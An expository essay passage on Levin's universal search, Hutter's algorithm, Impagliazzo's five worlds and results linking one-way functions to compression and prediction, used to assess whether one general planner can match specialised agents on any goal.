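In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a way to invert functions without any insight into them. The same program searches for a good method of inverting each function and uses it. As the targets get longer, the program's running time stays within a fixed factor of the fastest method's. That factor is too large for this to prove the single-planner claim, that one fixed planner does about as well on any goal as an agent specialised for that goal.

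### Running every program at once

If you have two programs for a problem and don't know which is faster, you can run both at half speed and stop when one finishes. As *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains, this takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin's search extends the idea to all possible programs.

Universal search gives a program of length l bits a 2^−l share of the computer's time, since infinitely many programs can't have equal shares. No program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the shares add up to no more than one. If the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, they would get a half, a quarter, an eighth and an eighth.

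Suppose the goal is to find a y with g(y) = x, where g is quick to compute. An ordinary computer can run the search in rounds, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. In round k, take every program of up to k bits and give it x as its input.
2. Run each program of length l for up to 2^(k−l) steps.
3. If a program prints some y, compute g(y) and compare it with x. The steps for this check come out of the program's allowance.
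4. Stop if they match. Otherwise start the next round, which doubles every allowance.

Most of the programs are nonsense and many print wrong answers, so the search has to check each answer. But nobody has to know which program solves the problem or prove that it always works.

Suppose that some program of length l finds a preimage in t steps, including the check. It will succeed in the first round k where 2^(k−l) ≥ t, so 2^k ≥ 2^l × t. Because the shares add up to at most one, all the programs together use at most 2^k steps in that round. The earlier rounds used fewer than 2^k steps in total, so the whole search takes fewer than 2 × 2^k steps. The previous round was too short for the program to finish, so 2^k is less than 2 × 2^l × t. The search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2^l × t steps, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs.

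The 4 comes from rounding and from restarting every program in each round. If all the programs could really run in parallel, the bound would be 2^l × t, the form Hutter (2002) gives in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. Either way, the factor depends on the length of the best program and not on the target. If that program takes n³ steps on n-bit targets, the search takes some constant times n³.

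In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) orders the answers the search finds by the length of the program that produces them plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A 10-bit program that takes 2³⁰ steps and a 30-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps both score 40, so the search finishes them at about the same time. Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov was unimpressed, finding this kind of optimality too abstract.

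### A 20-bit method and a 1,000-bit method

Suppose the best method for some inversion problem is a 20-bit program that takes a millisecond per target. The search then takes about 2²⁰ (1,048,576) milliseconds, which is about 17 minutes, or at most 70 minutes with the extra factor of 4. If the agent keeps the program it finds, it can invert the next target in a millisecond, just as a specialist would.

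But twenty bits is only two and a half typed letters. For a 1,000-bit program, about a line and a half of text, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰¹. If this program also takes a millisecond, the bound on the search time is about 3 × 10²⁹⁰ years.

In practice the search would finish sooner, because some of the programs simply print a fixed string. A program that prints a particular 256-bit string needs 256 bits for the string and a few more for the print instruction. The search therefore hits a 256-bit digest after about 2²⁵⁶ tries, multiplied by a modest factor, whether or not there is a clever method. A method that takes 2³⁰ steps would beat this only if it were no longer than about 30 bytes. A program that merely computes SHA-512 takes a few kilobytes, so an attack that short would be astonishing.

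For long enough targets, though, Levin's search beats brute force even when the method it has to find is 1,000 bits long. Suppose a hash function has digests of adjustable length n, and a 1,000-bit program finds preimages in n³ steps. Levin's search takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n³ steps and brute force takes about 2^n, so they take equally long when n is around 1,030 bits. With 2,000-bit digests, Levin's search needs about 2¹⁰³³ steps instead of 2²⁰⁰⁰. The guarantee therefore starts to help only when the problem is already far too big for any computer.

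Levin doubts that the factor has to be so large. He argues that we must have some efficient and fairly universal way of guessing, because our brains evolved for jumping in trees and yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He asks whether every algorithm for problems such as colouring a network with three colours can be sped up tenfold on infinitely many inputs, a question that is still open. The main obstacle, he says, is that each bit the programming language wastes doubles the search time, so a language in which good ideas had very short names would make the search far faster.

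The shares don't have to be 2^−l, either. If a program's share is P, the slowdown is about 1/P, as *The New AI* sets out. Suppose a language model would write the right 1,000-bit method once in a million attempts. Sampling programs from the model would then reduce the factor from 10³⁰¹ to a million. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) reconsiders Levin's guarantees with language models in place of an abstract universal computer. This is probably closer to how people and AI systems find attacks, but the speedup depends on the model having learned something relevant. A model trained on mathematics papers might have given the attack on SIKE a reasonable probability, because the theorem behind it was already in print, but it would give almost no probability to a really new kind of attack.

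### Goals without a cheap check

Levin's search only works if the agent can quickly check whether it has succeeded. The agent can do this for preimages, but not for the goal about the digest of the universe or the sealed goal whose text its author has destroyed. The search also can't show that a puzzle has no solution, because there is no answer to check and the search runs for ever.

Universal search is also awkward to apply to making paperclips. Each program would have to print a plan, and the direct way to check a plan is to carry it out and count the paperclips. The search would try a vast number of bad plans before any good one, and the first few might destroy the factory. The agent could check plans in a simulation instead, but then the winning plan might pass only because of a mistake in the simulation.

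Hutter's algorithm replaces the check with a proof. One process lists all proofs, looking for those that show a program solves the problem within a stated time. Another works out which of those programs has the best time limit for the present input, and a third runs the best one found so far. The algorithm takes at most five times as long as the fastest provably correct program, plus some additional time. It works for any precisely specified problem, and its main running time has no multiplicative factor of 2^l. But finding a proof of 1,000 bits can take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and Hutter calls his bounds on the additional time "tremendous". He accepts that the method doesn't help with poorly specified problems.

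### What generality costs

The single-planner claim is therefore true only on a very generous reading, in which "about as well" ignores constant factors and the goals are easy to check. Yudkowsky's 95 per cent standard, which he proposed for a different claim, allows a slowdown of about 5 per cent, but running just two programs side by side can cause a slowdown of up to 100 per cent. Universal search doesn't refute the claim either, because some other planner might find long methods without trying every program, as cryptographers do.

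Whether any planner could pass depends on what the specialists have that the planner lacks. If the hash function is one-way, no efficient planner can match most specialists that have preimages built in, so the claim is false. If the planner receives everything the specialist has, including its method, it can run that method, so the claim is trivial.

A planner that receives only the goal has to discover the method itself. It will do worse than the specialist at first, because the specialist's designers discovered the method in advance. For example, cryptographers took years to find the attack on SIKE that anybody can now run. But a planner that remembers what it has learned has to make each discovery only once, so it could come close to the specialist's performance if it pursues the same kind of goal for long enough. The single-planner claim therefore fails for unfamiliar goals but may be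 roughly true for familiar ones.

Two objections to orthogonality are really about this claim. One comes from a forum exchange. Someone defended the thesis by describing an agent that generates possible actions, predicts their consequences and picks the best by any criterion you like. The defender thought it would be mysterious if this worked for only one criterion. A critic replied that such an agent makes extremely poor use of its computing power, and that even with 10⁴⁰ flops it would be dumber than a housecat on many tasks. He added that some functions are much easier to invert than others, so for some goals there are far better ways to find the right action than trying everything.

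Even if simulating a plan took only one operation, 10⁴⁰ operations would not be enough to cover every sequence of 133 yes-or-no decisions. So the critic is right that a simulate-and-choose planner would compete poorly with a specialist, which counts against the single-planner claim. His remark about functions that are hard to invert also counts against the success claim, that every goal has an agent that achieves it efficiently. It doesn't count against the parity claim, because a paid agent would have to invert the same function. He added that a clever system of this kind would first improve its own architecture, which is close to what Levin's search does when it looks for methods instead of actions.

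The blogger Beren raises the other objection in *Orthogonality is expensive*, which distinguishes between orthogonality in design and at runtime. Orthogonality in design means that people could build an agent for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that one agent could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Beren argues only against the need for orthogonality at runtime. A fully flexible agent would have a world model, a planner and a reward function as separate parts, so anyone could swap the reward function without changing the rest. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation. Many AI systems instead learn directly which actions earn a particular reward, and what they learn may be useless for another reward. They may not even learn facts about the world that don't affect the reward they trained on.

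This is a good argument against the single-planner claim, but not against the success or parity claims, which allow a different agent for each goal. If anything, it helps the parity claim, since an agent built for one goal might outperform a hired generalist. One commenter on the post thought orthogonality in design was the core of the thesis and was confused until he found the footnote that set it aside. Beren agreed to move the footnote into the main text.

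Beren also appeals to the no-free-lunch theorem, by which all search methods do equally well on average over every possible function. This argument is less convincing, because nearly all of those functions are patternless and nobody could write them down, let alone want to optimise them. Another commenter suggested that large language models are good at pursuing any goal that would be plausible in their training data. Claude's attacks on several quite different ciphers fit this suggestion. A fully general planner may be "prohibitively expensive", as Beren puts it, but one that covers the goals people give it seems feasible.

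### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Levin's search can only be as fast as the fastest method that exists, and there may be no fast method for finding preimages. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might be living in, and theorists still don't know which one is ours.

| World | Problems in NP | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | All easy (P = NP, or close to it) | No one-way functions |
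| Heuristica | Hard only on inputs that rarely come up | No one-way functions |
| Pessiland | Some are hard on typical inputs | No one-way functions |
| Minicrypt | Some are hard on typical inputs | One-way functions, but no public-key encryption |
| Cryptomania | Some are hard on typical inputs | One-way functions and public-key encryption |

In Algorithmica, Heuristica and Pessiland, polynomial-time algorithms can find preimages for random targets, so these targets are no obstacle to the success claim asymptotically. Such algorithms might still be too slow for SHA-256. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but for n = 256 it takes 2⁸⁰⁰ steps, far more than brute force.

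Pessiland is so named because it has neither good algorithms for NP nor secure cryptography. Ruling it out would mean proving that if NP problems are hard on average, one-way functions exist. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, reduce this to a question about estimating the length of the shortest program that correctly labels most of a set of examples. They use a number ℓ that measures how much outside help a program needs to generate the examples. NP is hard on average exactly when it is hard on average to estimate that length to within a factor of ℓ^(1−o(1)), which grows slightly more slowly than ℓ. One-way functions exist exactly when it is hard to estimate the length to within a factor of Cℓ, for some large enough constant C. Closing the gap between the two factors would rule out Pessiland. Hirahara and Nanashima think this will take new ideas, even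 though the gap looks small.

Even in Pessiland, some secrecy might survive. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes that quantum cryptography may be possible without one-way functions.

### A function that is one-way if any function is

Levin also found a function that is one-way if any one-way function exists. Liu and Pass (2020) outline it in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. The function splits its input into a very short program M, of about log₂ n bits, and an n-bit string x, then runs M on x and outputs the result. A precise definition also stops M after a set number of steps, such as n², and includes M in the output. Without M in the output, anyone could invert the function by choosing as M a program that copies its input.

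If n is 1,048,576, then M has 20 bits, and a random input has a 1 in n chance of containing any particular 20-bit program. Suppose one of those programs computes a one-way function. An inverter will then fail on nearly 1 in n inputs or more, however well it does on the rest. This is only weak one-wayness, but a standard construction strengthens it by applying the function to many independent inputs at once, so that an inverter must succeed on all of them.

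A critic of the success claim can therefore point to one family of goals that is hard if any inversion problem is hard on average. The construction has much the same drawback as universal search. If the shortest program for a one-way function has 1,000 bits, that program appears in Levin's function only when the input length n reaches 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and an input that long wouldn't fit in the observable universe. Liu and Pass call the construction ingenious but artificial.

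### Why preimages limit prediction

A machine can pick a random string, print its digest and then print the string. Anyone who could predict the string from the digest would have found a preimage. So if one-way functions exist, there are fast machines whose output no efficient agent can predict, even though a few lines of code describe them completely.

The converse, that efficient prediction is possible if no one-way functions exist, is more surprising. Suppose a machine secretly picks a number from 1 to 4, prints whether it is odd or even, and then prints the number. After seeing "odd", you can predict the next output by picking at random from the secret numbers that fit, 1 and 3, and running the machine forward. Finding a number that fits what you have seen is an inversion problem. The choice has to be random, since always picking 1 would give bad predictions. Theorists have shown that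 if no one-way functions exist, efficient algorithms can return nearly random preimages, which in this example are the numbers that fit.

Impagliazzo and Levin called this kind of prediction universal extrapolation in a 1990 paper. As Liu and Pass describe it, the predictor receives the beginning of a polynomial-time machine's output and has to produce a random continuation that the machine could have generated. Impagliazzo and Levin showed that some efficient predictor can do this for each such machine exactly when one-way functions don't exist.

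*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a precise version. Let M(x; r) be the output of an efficient randomised program M on input x, using random bits r. For every M and every polynomial p, there must be an efficient algorithm N that takes x and M(x; r) and returns bits r′. The pair (r′, M(x; r)) must be within a statistical distance of 1/p(n) of the pair (r, M(x; r)), where n is the length of x. This means that no test could tell the pairs apart with an advantage of more than 1/p(n). N must achieve this for infinitely many lengths n, and for every x of each such length. N may have extra data built in for each length.

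Liu and Pass connect one-way functions to compression as well. They define Kᵗ(x) as the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. Unlike the code length that Taylor used, this takes running time into account. They prove that for every polynomial t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n, with ε greater than zero, the following statements are equivalent:

- One-way functions exist.
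- There is a polynomial p such that no probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm computes Kᵗ correctly on more than a 1 − 1/p(n) share of n-bit strings.

The second condition is called "mildly hard-on-average" because an algorithm may still be right nearly all the time. Approximate answers are easy. Fewer than 1 in 500 strings can be shortened by ten bits or more, so guessing that x can't be compressed is usually almost right. It is hard to get the last few bits right, or to spot the rare strings that have a hidden pattern.

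Liu and Pass get from compression to one-way functions with a function that takes a length and a program of that length, runs the program for t(n) steps, and outputs the length and the result. Anyone who could invert it could find Kᵗ(x) by trying lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on until some program printed x. In the other direction, one-way functions can be used to stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random to every efficient algorithm. The seed and the stretching program are a short description of this string, so an algorithm that computed Kᵗ could distinguish it from a random one. An algorithm allowed some mistakes might make them on exactly these strings, so Liu and Pass designed a generator whose outputs are too widely spread for that to happen.

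Levin summarises Ray Solomonoff's rule for prediction, in which the likelihood of a continuation falls exponentially with the length of its shortest description. A continuation that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. An agent that could compress its data by finding short, fast programs for it could therefore predict what comes next. Levin points out that finding these programs is itself an inversion problem.

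### Learning without one-way functions

Impagliazzo and Levin gave no details of their prediction algorithm. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) supplied them in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. They consider a source that starts in a secret state of s bits and may change state as it sends messages, such as two people holding an encrypted conversation. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient learner can observe the source for O(s/(ε²δ)) rounds and then, with probability 1 − δ, imitate its next message to within a statistical distance of ε. For a 128-bit secret and ε = δ = 0.1, that is some constant times 128,000 rounds. Conversely, if such a learner exists for every source of this kind, there are no one-way functions.

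Even much weaker learners would break cryptography. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) compares five kinds of efficient learning. The weakest only has to predict yes-or-no labels slightly better than a coin toss, on average over efficiently generated rules and examples. If one-way functions exist, somebody can label examples with a keyed function that looks random to every efficient algorithm. No learner can predict truly random labels better than chance, so an efficient learner that could predict these labels better than chance would distinguish the function from a random one.

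Goldberg and colleagues explain that the success of machine learning doesn't contradict this. The limit applies to learners that can handle any rule a small circuit can compute, and nobody has shown that practical systems can do that. An agent might still predict weather, prices or human behaviour very well, because those needn't hide a pattern the way a cipher does. One-way functions rule out an efficient agent that can predict every efficient source.

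The optimistic results for a world without one-way functions come with conditions too:

- **The source must be efficient.** The learner's running time grows with the source's, so a source that took 2²⁰⁰ steps over each symbol would be out of reach.
- **The learner works on average.** It succeeds for most secrets that an efficient process would generate, and at most points in the sequence. A particular unlucky secret could defeat it.
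- **The lengths matter.** A function already fails to be one-way if somebody can invert it at infinitely many input lengths, even if it resists at all the others. To get learners that work at every large enough length, Hirahara and Nanashima assume that no function is hard to invert even at infinitely many lengths.

Hirahara and Nanashima describe the unlucky cases using computational depth. A string is deep if it has a short description but computing the string from that description takes a very long time. Their learners can take time exponential in the depth of the data, but efficient processes rarely produce deep strings. If the time limit t is well above the running time of the process, the chance that the depth at t exceeds k is at most 2^(−k + log t), up to a constant factor. With t = 2³⁰, the chance of a depth above 60 is at most about one in a billion, ignoring the constant factor.

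Heuristica allows a stronger result. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a predictor that works for any unknown efficient source, assuming an algorithm can handle time-bounded compression. Goldberg and colleagues explain that in Heuristica an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded compressibility for every string, not only typical ones, which is enough for prediction. An agent in that world could find preimages for random digests and predict any efficient source in polynomial time, but it could still fail on a digest that somebody had found a way to make unusually hard.
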